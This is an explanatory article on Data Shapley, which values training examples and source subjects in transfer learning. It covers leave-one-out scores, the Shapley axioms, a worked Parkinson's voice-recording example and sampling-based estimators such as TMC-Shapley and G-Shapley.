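# Data Shapley: valuing training examples and source subjects in transfer learning

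## What it means to value training data, and what transfer learning adds

Data Shapley measures how much each part of a training dataset contributes to a machine-learning model. Its rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something together can divide the proceeds. Pieces of data take the place of the people, and the model's performance, usually its accuracy on new cases, takes the place of the proceeds. A piece can be a labelled photograph, one patient's medical records, or a whole corpus of text in one language. Each piece gets a number, which is positive if adding the piece tends to improve the model and negative if adding it tends to make the model worse.

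One of the first reasons for valuing training data was to decide how to pay for it. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a "data market" they were building with a large American hospital. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and someone has to decide how to split the payment. Data values also have less commercial uses, such as looking for labelling errors among the examples that hurt a model, or finding out which borrowed data help when one's own data are scarce.

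### Training, validation and test data

In supervised learning, an algorithm builds a model from examples that pair an input with the correct output. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, imagine 1,000 patients who each supply a medical history and a record of whether they have been diagnosed with heart disease. Each history and its diagnosis form one instance. The algorithm adjusts a small neural network until it predicts the diagnoses from the histories reasonably well. The resulting model can then make a prediction from a new patient's history.

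Nobody can judge the model fairly on those same 1,000 patients, because it may have memorised their diagnoses. Practitioners hold back some labelled data, normally in two portions. They use the validation set repeatedly to compare versions of the model as they build it, and leave the test set alone until the end. In data valuation, the score on the validation set determines what each training instance is worth. Anyone who then removes the low-value instances has tuned the training data to the validation set, including its quirks, and needs the untouched test set to find out whether the improvement is real. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 pictures from a web image search, computed the values with 400 images made by experts, and measured the final accuracy on another 400.

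A value computed this way depends on what Ghorbani and Zou treat as the three parts of the set-up: the training set, the learning algorithm and the performance metric. A patient's value can change if a simpler model replaces the neural network, or if the task is to predict the age at which heart disease begins instead of whether it occurs. Zou said the value is "not meant to be an intrinsic value for a piece of data" in *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

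The metric can cover a single prediction. Suppose the model puts one patient at high risk, and her doctor wants to know which earlier patients' records led to that. The metric is then the model's loss on her case alone, which measures how far the prediction is from the truth, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, arrange the resulting values in a grid with a row for each training instance and a column for each test instance. The average along a row estimates that training instance's value for overall performance. With Shapley values, an analyst can work through the test cases one at a time and combine the results afterwards, as *Local Shapley* (2026) notes. The average can hide opposing effects, though, because a training instance that helps with half of the test patients and misleads the model about the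 other half may come out near zero.

### Leaving one instance out

The obvious way to value an instance is to train the model again without it and see how much performance drops. Write N for the full training set and v(S) for the score of a model trained on a subset S. The leave-one-out value of instance i is

v(N) − v(N \ {i})

where N \ {i} is the full set with i removed. Statisticians have worked this way for decades; Cook's distance, from 1977, measures how far a linear regression moves when the analyst deletes one point. The method is easy to explain, and it costs one extra training run per instance.

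Leave-one-out valuation goes wrong when the data are redundant. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained on a dataset with two exact copies of an important point. Removing either copy leaves the classifier unchanged, so each copy has a leave-one-out value of zero or close to it. Near-copies cause a similar problem. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners with nearly identical material. A royalty scheme based on leave-one-out might pay neither of them, even if the model depends heavily on what they both supplied.

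Brajovic and colleagues give a small example that shows how much credit leave-one-out valuation misses. Eight training points form four clusters, of sizes three, two, two and one. The model classifies a cluster's test cases correctly as long as the training set contains at least one point from that cluster. Removing any single point from the three larger clusters changes nothing, so those seven points get a leave-one-out value of zero, and only the point in the cluster of one gets a positive value. If each cluster is worth u, the whole dataset is worth 4u, but the leave-one-out values add up to only u. The Shapley values are u/3 for each point in the cluster of three, u/2 for each point in the clusters of two, and u for the single point, which add up to 4u.

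That example happens to include a point with no duplicate. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves that in an idealised dataset of interchangeable points, with at least two points in every group, every point has a leave-one-out value of zero. Real data never fit this ideal exactly, but duplicates are common in widely used datasets.

Training noise also makes leave-one-out values less reliable. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same data can produce slightly different neural networks, and that difference can be larger than the effect of removing one example. Ghorbani and Zou used leave-one-out values to look for mislabelled examples in three datasets, each with a different kind of model. The method worked reasonably well with logistic regression, but only about as well as random inspection with the other two models. The experiment doesn't show whether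 redundancy or noise caused these poor results.

A value of zero can correctly describe the effect of removing one example while keeping the rest. If one of two patients with identical records withdraws from a study, the model performs just as well without that record. But both records receive a zero, so deleting all the data valued at zero would remove both and could make the model worse.

### Players, coalitions and utility

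A training instance's contribution depends on the other data in the training set. Leave-one-out measures that contribution only when the instance is added to all the other data, where redundancy is greatest. Data Shapley averages the contribution over many subsets of the other data, from the empty set upwards.

The terms used in data valuation come from game theory. A player is the unit being valued, which may be a single instance, all the data from one person, or a whole dataset. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as the players. A coalition S is a subset of the players, and its utility v(S) is the score of a model trained on their combined data. A player's marginal contribution is the change in utility when that player joins a coalition.

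Jia and colleagues picture the rule as collecting everybody's data in a random order and crediting each person, on arrival, with whatever their data add to the data already there. Each person's share is the average of their credits over every possible order. If two patients have identical records and the second copy adds nothing, whichever of them arrives first takes all the credit for what the records contribute. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so they get equal shares. Shapley showed that this is the only way to divide the total that meets a short list of fairness conditions. The drawback is the amount of computation, because a set of n players has 2ⁿ coalitions and each needs its own trained model. Even 30 players would require more than a billion models.

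Data Shapley is easy to confuse with SHAP, a method published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017 that introduced many people to Shapley values in machine learning. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, survey a range of uses that share one rule but differ in their players and utility. In SHAP, the players are the input features of one case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The model stays fixed, and the analyst works out how its prediction changes as features are added or removed. In Data Shapley, the players are the training data, and each new coalition requires training a new model. A cardiologist might learn from SHAP that a patient's age raised her predicted risk, and from Data Shapley that the records from a certain clinic made the model worse at predicting risk. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in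 Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these feature attribution and data attribution, and argue that they apply much the same techniques to different parts of the system.

### Borrowing data from other people

So far the training data have come from the same population as the cases the model has to handle. Often there are too few such data to train on. Suppose someone with Parkinson's disease has just started recording their voice at home so that a model can estimate how severe the disease is. The recordings are informative because the disease often affects the voice early, up to five years before a clinical diagnosis. But the relation between voice and severity may differ from patient to patient, as Xue, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Patient-Specific Game-Based Transfer Method for Parkinson's Disease Severity Prediction*. That argues for a separate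 model for each patient. A new patient has too few recordings to train one, but other patients have already made many.

Borrowing other patients' recordings is a form of transfer learning, which uses data or knowledge from one setting to improve predictions in another. The new patient is the target, the borrowed data are the source, and each patient who supplies them is a source subject. The target's own few recordings must be split among training, validation and the final test. Ghorbani and Zou's skin-lesion experiment also used transfer learning, with web images as the source and expert images as the target. Dropping the web images with negative values and giving the more valuable ones more weight raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.

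Data from other people helps most when the target person has little data of their own. *Instance-Based Transfer Learning with Similarity-Aware Subject Selection for Cross-Subject SSVEP-Based BCIs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies brain–computer interfaces in which a person looks at one of several flickering lights and a computer identifies which one from signals recorded on the scalp. On a public dataset with 35 people and 40 lights, a method that used only the target person's data was 71.06% accurate with two blocks of training trials, while a method that also used data from similar source subjects was 82.38% accurate. With five blocks, the accuracies were 90.64% and 92.86%.

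Source data can also hurt performance on the target, which is negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the first formal treatment, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, restate the measure that came out of it, the negative transfer gap:

gap = (target error with source and target data) − (target error with target data alone)

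The same algorithm produces both errors, and a positive gap means that the source data hurt performance. Computing the gap requires labelled target data, which is scarce.

The survey names differences between source and target as the main cause, and also lists poor source data, noisy target data and unsuitable algorithms. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decoding brain signals, distinguishes two kinds of difference between people. Covariate shift means that the recordings themselves differ from one person to the next. Concept shift means that the same pattern in a recording goes with different labels in different people; for example, a hoarse voice might mean advanced disease in one patient and very little in another. Comparing recordings can reveal covariate shift but not concept shift, which is a difference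 in how recordings relate to labels.

A pool of source subjects can help overall even when some of its members do harm. In the flickering-light experiments, accuracy was highest with a fairly strict similarity threshold and fell as Wang and colleagues relaxed the threshold to include people less like the target. They describe the fall as negative transfer. Yet their method beat using only the target's own data even with every source subject included, so by the definition above the gap was not positive. The harm came from adding particular people to a pool that still helped overall. Stricter selection made no significant difference on a dataset of only 11 people, probably because dropping anyone from so small a pool leaves too little to learn from. In principle, Data Shapley suits this situation. It treats each source subject as a player and the score on the target's validation data as the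 utility. A negative value marks someone whose data make the model worse on average across the possible coalitions.

### How the idea developed

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. Others applied it to voting, bargaining and resource allocation, and machine-learning researchers later used it to score input features. Two groups applied it to training data in 2019. Jia and colleagues focused on computing the values faster. Ghorbani and Zou, who describe the other group's paper as parallel work, presented theirs that June under the title *Data Shapley*, which became the method's name. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both papers with pioneering the approach and notes its spread in healthcare research.

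Later work valued whole sources of data instead of single examples. In *Evaluating the Values of Sources in Transfer Learning*, Parvez and Chang (2021) treated languages and text domains as the players, arguing that earlier rankings, including leave-one-out, ignored how sources work in combination. A year later, Xue and colleagues treated patients as the players. Earlier Parkinson's researchers had used Shapley values to find out which features mattered to a model, but Xue and colleagues used them to decide which other patients, and which of those patients' recordings, a new patient's model should learn from.

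## How the Shapley value divides credit, with a worked example

A version of that problem with three source patients is small enough to work out by hand. The target patient has made a few voice recordings, and patients A, B and C have each made many. A research team trains models to estimate disease severity on a clinical scale, each using the target's own recordings plus those of some, all or none of the source patients. The team then measures each model's mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true severity scores, on the target's validation recordings. The utility of a coalition is the number of points by which adding its data lowers that error. The empty coalition has a utility of zero because its model uses only the target's data.

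Take these invented results:

| Source patients added | Fall in mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 |
| C | −0.1 |
| A and B | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0.5 |

A's and B's recordings are interchangeable. Either set lowers the error by 0.4 points, and having both is no better than having one. C's recordings make the model slightly worse on their own, but they lower the error by a further 0.1 points when A's or B's are already in the training set. This could happen if C has an unusual voice and is also the only source patient with severe symptoms. The model would have to learn from A or B how voice normally relates to severity before it could learn anything useful from C.

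### Averaging over orders and over coalitions

Three patients can join in six orders. In each order, every patient gets credit for the change in utility when their data arrive.

| Joining order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
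| Average | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.033 |

The 0.6 appears when C comes first, because C's data lower the utility to −0.1 and whoever joins next raises it to 0.5. The averages in the bottom row are the Shapley values.

For n players, the same calculation is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φᵢ is the value of player i, the sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of players who come before i in each order. The formula also has a version that never mentions orders:

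φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The two versions agree because many orders put the same players ahead of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different sequences before i, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences afterwards. Multiplying the two numbers gives the number of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i, and all those orders give i the same credit. Dividing by n! turns the count into a probability, which is how Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, interprets the weight. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single patient and 1/3 for a pair. A's value is therefore

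(1/3 × 0.4) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.233

The four terms are A's marginal contributions to nobody, to B, to C, and to B and C together.

### Why three ways of scoring the patients disagree

In a random order, a player is equally likely to arrive in any position. The Shapley value is therefore also the unweighted mean of the player's average contributions at each position, which makes it easy to compare with simpler scores.

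| Source patient | Joining first | Joining second, on average | Joining last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.233 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.233 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 |

Scoring each source patient alone uses only the "joining first" column. A and B look equally good and C looks harmful, so a team using this method would probably leave C out and get an improvement of 0.4 instead of the available 0.5. Leave-one-out uses only the "joining last" column, where A and B look worthless because each can replace the other, and C scores highest, at 0.1. A team that kept only C on that basis would get a worse model than if it had used no source data.

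The Shapley values rank the patients the same way as scoring each one alone, but C's value is now positive. They also give A and B credit for the improvement that either could supply. But they don't identify the best pair to keep. A and B have the highest values but together give only 0.4, while either of them with C gives 0.5.

The sizes of the values are also hard to interpret. A's value is seven times C's, yet removing A from the full set leaves the error unchanged, while removing C raises it by 0.1. Rozemberczki and colleagues ask whether a data point with twice the Shapley value of another is twice as valuable, and argue that nobody can answer without an interpretable definition of the game. In this game, the values are shares of a 0.5-point improvement, averaged over joining orders. C's share is 0.033, although C always raises or lowers the error by 0.1 when it joins.

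### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders is an intuitive way to share credit, but so are other averages. The usual argument for this one is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the utility of the full set minus that of the empty set.
- Symmetry: if two players make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they have equal values.
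- Null player: a player who never changes the utility of any coalition has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if one utility is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values under those two.

Shapley himself used three axioms. His "carrier" axiom combined efficiency with the null-player condition, as Narahari's notes explain.

The notes also contain a proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms. It starts with simple games in which the axioms determine every player's share. In each game, a coalition scores 1 if it contains everyone in a chosen group D and 0 otherwise. Players outside D never change the score, so they get zero. Players inside D are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and since the shares must add up to 1, each gets 1 divided by the size of D.

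Any game in which the empty coalition scores zero is a weighted sum of these simple games, and there is only one set of weights that works. To find a group's weight, take its utility and subtract the weights of all the smaller groups inside it. In the patient example, the weights for A, B and C alone are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1. The pair A and B has a utility of 0.4, so its weight is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.4, which corrects for counting the same improvement twice. The other two pairs have weights of 0.2 each, and the group of three has −0.2. Linearity requires the values in the whole game to be the sum of the values in the simple games, with each weight split equally among the members of its group:

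A's value = 0.4 − 0.4/2 + 0.2/2 − 0.2/3 = 0.233

Any rule that obeys the four axioms has to give this answer. Checking that the Shapley formula does obey them completes the proof.

Some accounts of Data Shapley leave out efficiency, the axiom that matters most here. It requires the values to add up to the total improvement. The null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions alone don't fix the formula up to a constant, although Ghorbani and Zou state that they do. Leave-one-out values satisfy all three conditions, and so do many other rules. Leave-one-out fails only on efficiency, because its values in the example add up to 0.1 and the total improvement is 0.5. Ghorbani and Zou's appendix also gives the constant as 1/n!, but it should be 1/n in their version of the formula.

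### Are these fair demands to make of training data?

Efficiency does more than any other axiom to single out the Shapley value, and it is also the one researchers dispute most. The case for it is strongest when the values are used to split money. If a hospital has a fixed sum to pay its patients, their shares should add up to that sum. Jia and colleagues call this condition group rationality, because a rational group would expect to distribute everything it had earned.

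*DeRDaVa* (2023), a paper on valuing data that their owners may later delete, points out that a model's performance, unlike money, doesn't need to be transferred to the people who supplied the data. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, add that multiplying every value by the same positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking is enough for someone who only wants to find the worst examples in a dataset.

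Dropping efficiency while keeping the other axioms gives a family of rules called semivalues. They all average marginal contributions but differ in how they weight coalitions of different sizes. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proposes valuing training data with the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that weights every coalition equally. In the patient example, the Banzhaf value gives 0.25 each to A and B and 0.05 to C, a total of 0.55. A data market could scale these values down to fit its budget, but the scaled values would no longer be linear because the scaling factor would change with the utility.

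The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, and there is also a statistical argument against this. Kwon and Zou flipped the labels of a random 10% of the examples in training sets of 200, and compared the marginal contributions of correctly and wrongly labelled examples. The contributions differed clearly in small coalitions, but were hard to tell apart on all the datasets once coalitions had more than about 150 examples. The Shapley value gives those large coalitions a quarter of the total weight. This is a good reason to prefer other weights when looking for labelling errors, but it doesn't show that they would divide a payment more fairly.

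Few people object to the null-player axiom, which assigns zero value to a training example that never changes the utility. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) describes it and symmetry as the "fairness axioms" that many researchers consider essential. But whether an example changes the utility depends on how someone has chosen to measure utility. A medical record that only improves predictions for young women has a value of zero if the validation set contains no young women.

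Symmetry seems equally hard to reject unless the origin of the data matters. Suppose B's recordings were copies of A's that someone had uploaded under another name. A and B would still get 0.233 each, because the Shapley value depends only on the coalitions' utilities. Giving the original contributor more credit requires dropping symmetry, and *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) develops a version without it.

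Linearity is convenient, but less obviously fair. It lets a hospital that uses the same records in two models value them separately for each model and add the results. Yan and Procaccia have argued that the axiom is mainly a technical requirement with no natural meaning in machine learning. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derives the same rule without it, from symmetry, efficiency and a condition called strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if a change in the utility does not lower a player's marginal contribution to any coalition, it must not lower the player's value. This is much easier to defend to a patient than linearity. Young's proof assumes that separate groups never lose by combining. Redundant data such as A's and B's violate this assumption, but the same argument works without it.

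### Valuing data for a whole model or for one prediction

The axioms take the utility as given, so the analyst has to choose it before computing Shapley values. If the utility is accuracy on a validation set, the values measure how much each part of the training data contributes to the model's overall performance, while if it is the loss on one case, they measure the contribution to that single prediction.

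Linearity connects the two when the overall score is an average over cases. Accuracy is the average of a score that is 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. Mean absolute error is the average of the errors on the individual recordings. If v is the average of the single-case utilities v₁ to vₘ, then

φᵢ(v) = [φᵢ(v₁) + … + φᵢ(vₘ)] / m

If the target patient has two validation recordings, C's value of 0.033 could be the average of 0.300 for a recording made on a bad day and −0.233 for a recording made on a good day.

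The score used for each case has to be the same one that the metric averages. Averaging values based on each case's loss gives the values for average loss, not for accuracy. Some popular metrics, such as the F1 score, aren't averages over cases. F1 combines the proportion of flagged cases that are really positive with the proportion of positive cases that the model flags, so scoring the cases one at a time and averaging doesn't give the values for F1.

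The choice of metric can change the values a great deal. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for eight public datasets, first with accuracy as the utility and then with F1. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.95 on a breast-cancer dataset, 0.64 on a heart-disease dataset and −0.47 on a credit dataset. Both metrics are reasonable ways to judge a classifier, so there is no neutral answer to which examples in the credit data are most valuable.

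### What a negative value means

A Shapley value is an average over the joining orders, so a negative value doesn't mean that the player's data lower the utility in every order, or that deleting those data from the full training set would raise it.

A small change to the patient example shows the difference. Suppose the team decides that making predictions worse is three times as bad as making them better by the same amount is good. The utility of C alone becomes −0.3, and the other seven utilities stay as they were. C's value is now

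(1/3 × −0.3) + (1/6 × 0.1) + (1/6 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 0.1) = −0.033

C's value is negative only because the average gives a third of the weight to a model trained on the target and C alone, which the team would never use. Removing C from the full set would still raise the error by 0.1 points.

Accurate data can have a negative value. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 British health centres as sources of training data for predicting colon cancer, the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. In the population as a whole, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, and age was the model's strongest predictor. In Nottingham, there was no significant age difference between patients who were diagnosed and those who weren't. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this mismatch explains the negative value. Nottingham's records could be accurate and still pull the model away from a pattern that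 holds elsewhere.

### What a value depends on

C's value changed sign only because the utility changed. The order of the eight coalitions from worst to best stayed the same, and so did the model trained on everybody's data. Diehl and Wilson (2025) make this point more generally in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. For example, squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they can rank training examples differently. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) examines how values also shift with noise in the validation data and with how well those data cover the boundary between classes, even when they come from the same population as the training data.

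The values also depend on how the learning algorithm handles very little data. Diehl and Wilson give the example of an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. The regression has no unique solution for a coalition with fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to choose how to assign that coalition a utility. The analyst can switch to a regularised regression, which works with fewer records, or treat the coalition as no better than the empty set. This choice affects the values but not the final model. In an experiment on a credit dataset, Diehl and Wilson varied only the size below which a coalition counted as untrained, up to a tenth of the dataset. For the median person, the gap between the best and worst possible payout was about five times the average payout. This is less of a problem for a transfer-learning team that always includes the target's data, because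 the model has data to train on even when the coalition is empty.

The Shapley value averages over many models trained on parts of the data, so it describes the learning procedure more than any one trained model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) criticises retraining-based values for this reason. If a hospital wants to know which data shaped the model it uses, these values mostly describe other models.

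A player's value also depends on the other players. Suppose A withdraws from the example, while B's and C's recordings are unchanged. B's value rises from 0.233 to 0.5, because nobody else can now supply the same improvement, and C's falls from 0.033 to zero. A list of values therefore goes out of date as soon as someone adds or removes data.

### Counting the coalitions

The example required the utilities of 2³ = 8 coalitions, and each extra source patient doubles that number. With 20 patients there are 1,048,576 coalitions. If each model took a minute to train, training them all on a single computer would take about two years. With 40 patients it would take about two million years. Valuing individual instances would take far longer, because the number of coalitions for a training set of 1,000 instances has 302 digits.

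*Local Shapley* notes that computing even one player's value in an arbitrary game is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, and no known method does that quickly for every puzzle. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts, but for most, researchers estimate the values from a sample of orders or coalitions. Rozemberczki and colleagues point out that the estimates don't satisfy the axioms exactly, even though most papers cite those axioms as the reason for using Shapley values. They call this the greatest unresolved issue in applying the Shapley value to machine learning. In the patient example, a team that sampled only the orders A, B, C and C, A, B would give A 0.5 and B nothing, although the two patients' data are interchangeable.

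## Estimating the values by sampling and retraining

A got all the credit in those two orders only because it came before B in both. In a larger random sample, B would come first about half the time, and both averages would move towards 0.233. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples they average out at the exact values. But each step through an order requires training another model, so an analyst needs to know how few orders, and how little training, will give accurate enough estimates.

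### Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou save work by giving up on an order once there is little left to gain. They call their method truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, or TMC-Shapley, "Monte Carlo" being the general name for estimating a quantity from random draws. The analyst first scores a model trained on all the data and chooses a tolerance. The steps are then:

1. Set every instance's estimated value to zero.
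2. Put the instances in a random order and score the model that has no training data.
3. Compare the latest score with the full-data score. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, add the next instance, train a new model on everything added so far, and score it. If the gap is smaller, skip the training and carry the latest score forward.
4. Credit the new instance with the change in score, and update its running average. In the t-th order, the new average is (t − 1)/t times the old one plus 1/t times the latest credit.
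5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the order.
6. Go back to step 2 with a new order, and continue until the averages settle.

A score carried forward stays within the tolerance, so every remaining instance in that order gets a credit of zero.

Stopping early adds a bias. Suppose the team in the three-patient example sets a tolerance of 0.15 and works through all six orders, so there is no sampling error. The full-data utility is 0.5. Whenever A or B comes first, the utility reaches 0.4, which is within the tolerance, so the run stops and C gets no credit for the 0.1 it would have added. When C comes first, it still gets −0.1. A and B keep their exact values of 0.233, but C's value falls from 0.033 to −0.033.

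The total credit lost in any one order is smaller than the tolerance, because the remaining credits add up to the gap between the current score and the full-data score. A single instance can lose more than the tolerance, since large gains and losses can cancel out in the total. Data like C's, which help only after other data have been added, can lose the most credit.

Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the noise in the score. They resample the validation cases with replacement and measure how much the same model's score varies across the resamples. With 400 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the typical variation would be about two percentage points. They argue that there is no point in estimating the values more precisely than the score measures performance.

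On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 instances, small enough for an exact calculation, the TMC-Shapley estimates had correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 with the exact values. Truncation matters more in larger datasets. For sets of 100 and 1,000 instances, Ghorbani and Zou cut off every order at a fixed point and compared the resulting values with those from complete orders. Stopping after the first quarter of each order gave a rank correlation of around 0.8. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the first quarter takes about a sixteenth of the time needed for a complete order, because it contains the smallest coalitions.

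In *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) combined truncation with five sampling methods and found that truncation reduced the number of coalitions to score in most cases. It helps little when few coalitions come close to the full-data score. They suggest that stopping at 80% of that score instead of 90% would save more work, but warn that the lower threshold may increase the error.

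Step 6 does not define when the averages have settled, and Ghorbani and Zou's pseudocode gives no numerical criterion. Lin and colleagues compare the current estimates with five earlier sets and stop when the average relative change falls below 5%. This rule measures stability rather than accuracy. The thousandth order has a weight of only one thousandth in the running average, so the estimates barely move by that point, even if they are still some way from the exact values.

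### One gradient step per instance

Ghorbani and Zou's second algorithm, Gradient Shapley or G-Shapley, needs much less computation for each order. It works for models that learn by gradient descent, such as neural networks. Gradient descent calculates which small change in the model's parameters would most reduce the loss on some training instances, makes that change, and repeats. G-Shapley passes over the data only once for each order, while full training usually takes many passes.

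For each random order, the algorithm starts a model with random parameters and scores it. It then updates the parameters using the first instance alone:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(first instance; θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the parameters before and after the update, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The algorithm scores the model again and credits the first instance with the change in score. It then repeats this with each remaining instance in order, updating the same model. As before, it averages each instance's credit over orders. Ghorbani and Zou choose the learning rate that gives the best model after a single pass, which in their experiments was higher than the rate for normal training.

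One ordering of 1,000 instances now requires 1,000 gradient steps instead of 1,000 full training runs. It still requires 1,000 passes over the validation set, which may now take more computation than the gradient steps.

The saving comes with a change in what the algorithm measures. The credits describe a model that has seen each instance only once. They also depend on the sequence of the earlier instances, because the same three instances in a different sequence produce slightly different parameters. A coalition therefore no longer has a single utility, as the Shapley formula assumes. Ghorbani and Zou report how closely the two algorithms agree:

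| Data and model | Correlation between G-Shapley and TMC-Shapley |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 1,000 instances, logistic regression | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Synthetic data, 1,000 instances, neural network | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Breast cancer prediction, logistic regression | 0.86 |
| Skin cancer prediction, logistic regression | 0.77 |
| Clothing images, neural network | 0.62 |
| Flower photographs, logistic regression | 0.57 |

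The lowest figure comes from a logistic regression, so a simple model doesn't guarantee close agreement. G-Shapley still found mislabelled examples about as well as TMC-Shapley, and better than leave-one-out. That may be enough to decide which labels to check first, but correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 are a weak basis for payments. Lin and colleagues add that gradient shortcuts can make the estimates noisier, so they need more evaluations to converge, although each one takes less time.

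### How many orders are enough?

Statistical theory gives a number of orders that is certain to be enough. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, state it for one player:

m ≥ r² log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of complete random orders, ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one, r is the range of the player's marginal contributions, and log is the natural logarithm. The bound applies to any game in which that range is finite. For an error of at most 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, with 95% confidence and r = 1, it gives

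m ≥ log(40) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,400

Wu and colleagues use r = 1 for accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1. But an instance can lower accuracy as well as raise it, so its marginal contributions could in principle range from −1 to 1. A range of 2 would require four times as many orders, about 73,800.

An analyst who wants the value of only one instance needs two models per order, one with the instance and one without. Valuing all 1,000 instances in a dataset takes 1,000 models per order. With r = 1 and 95% confidence, the totals are:

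| Aim | Orders | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, error at most 0.01 | 18,400 | 37,000 |
| 1,000 instances, error at most 0.01 for any given one | 18,400 | 18.4 million |
| 1,000 instances, error at most 0.01 for all of them at once | 53,000 | 53 million |
| 1,000 instances, error at most 0.001 for any given one | 1.84 million | 1.84 billion |

At one second per model, training the models in the second row would take about seven months on a single computer. The estimates could still be too inaccurate to be useful. If 1,000 instances together raise accuracy by 0.8, their average value is 0.0008, and an error of 0.01 is more than twelve times that.

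The bound is pessimistic, though, because it allows contributions to vary across the whole range. Real contributions are usually much smaller, so the averages settle sooner, but they can still be noisy. Wu and colleagues valued 100 instances from each of nine datasets with logistic regression and 150 sampled orders, and repeated the calculation 30 times. The variances they report correspond to standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.009. When the utility is accuracy, the values of 100 instances can't add up to more than 1, so the average value is at most 0.01. The estimate for an instance of average value could therefore easily be near zero in one run and near twice its true value in another.

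The simplest way to reduce the computation is to have fewer players. Ghorbani and Zou sorted 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by age, sex and race and valued the groups, so going through one complete ordering took 146 trainings instead of 60,000. Treating whole source datasets as players reduces the computation in the same way.

### Learning about every player from each model

When an analyst adds instances one at a time, each model's score affects the credits of at most two instances, the one just added and the next one. Jia and colleagues try to learn about all the instances from every score. Their method borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory tests a mixture of many people's samples instead of testing each person separately.

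For each test, the analyst draws a coalition size k with a probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), which favours very small and very large coalitions. The analyst then picks a random coalition of that size and trains one model on it. The estimated difference between the values of players i and j is

φᵢ − φⱼ ≈ (Z/T) × Σ v(Sₜ)(βₜᵢ − βₜⱼ)

T is the number of tests, and βₜᵢ is 1 if player i was in the t-th coalition and 0 if not. Z is a constant that corrects for how the coalition sizes were drawn. A score counts towards i when the coalition included i but not j, and towards j when it included j but not i.

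The differences determine the values only when combined with the efficiency axiom, which fixes their sum. In the patient example, the exact difference is 0 between A and B and 0.2 between A and C, and the three values must add up to 0.5. The only solution is 0.233 for A and B and 0.033 for C.

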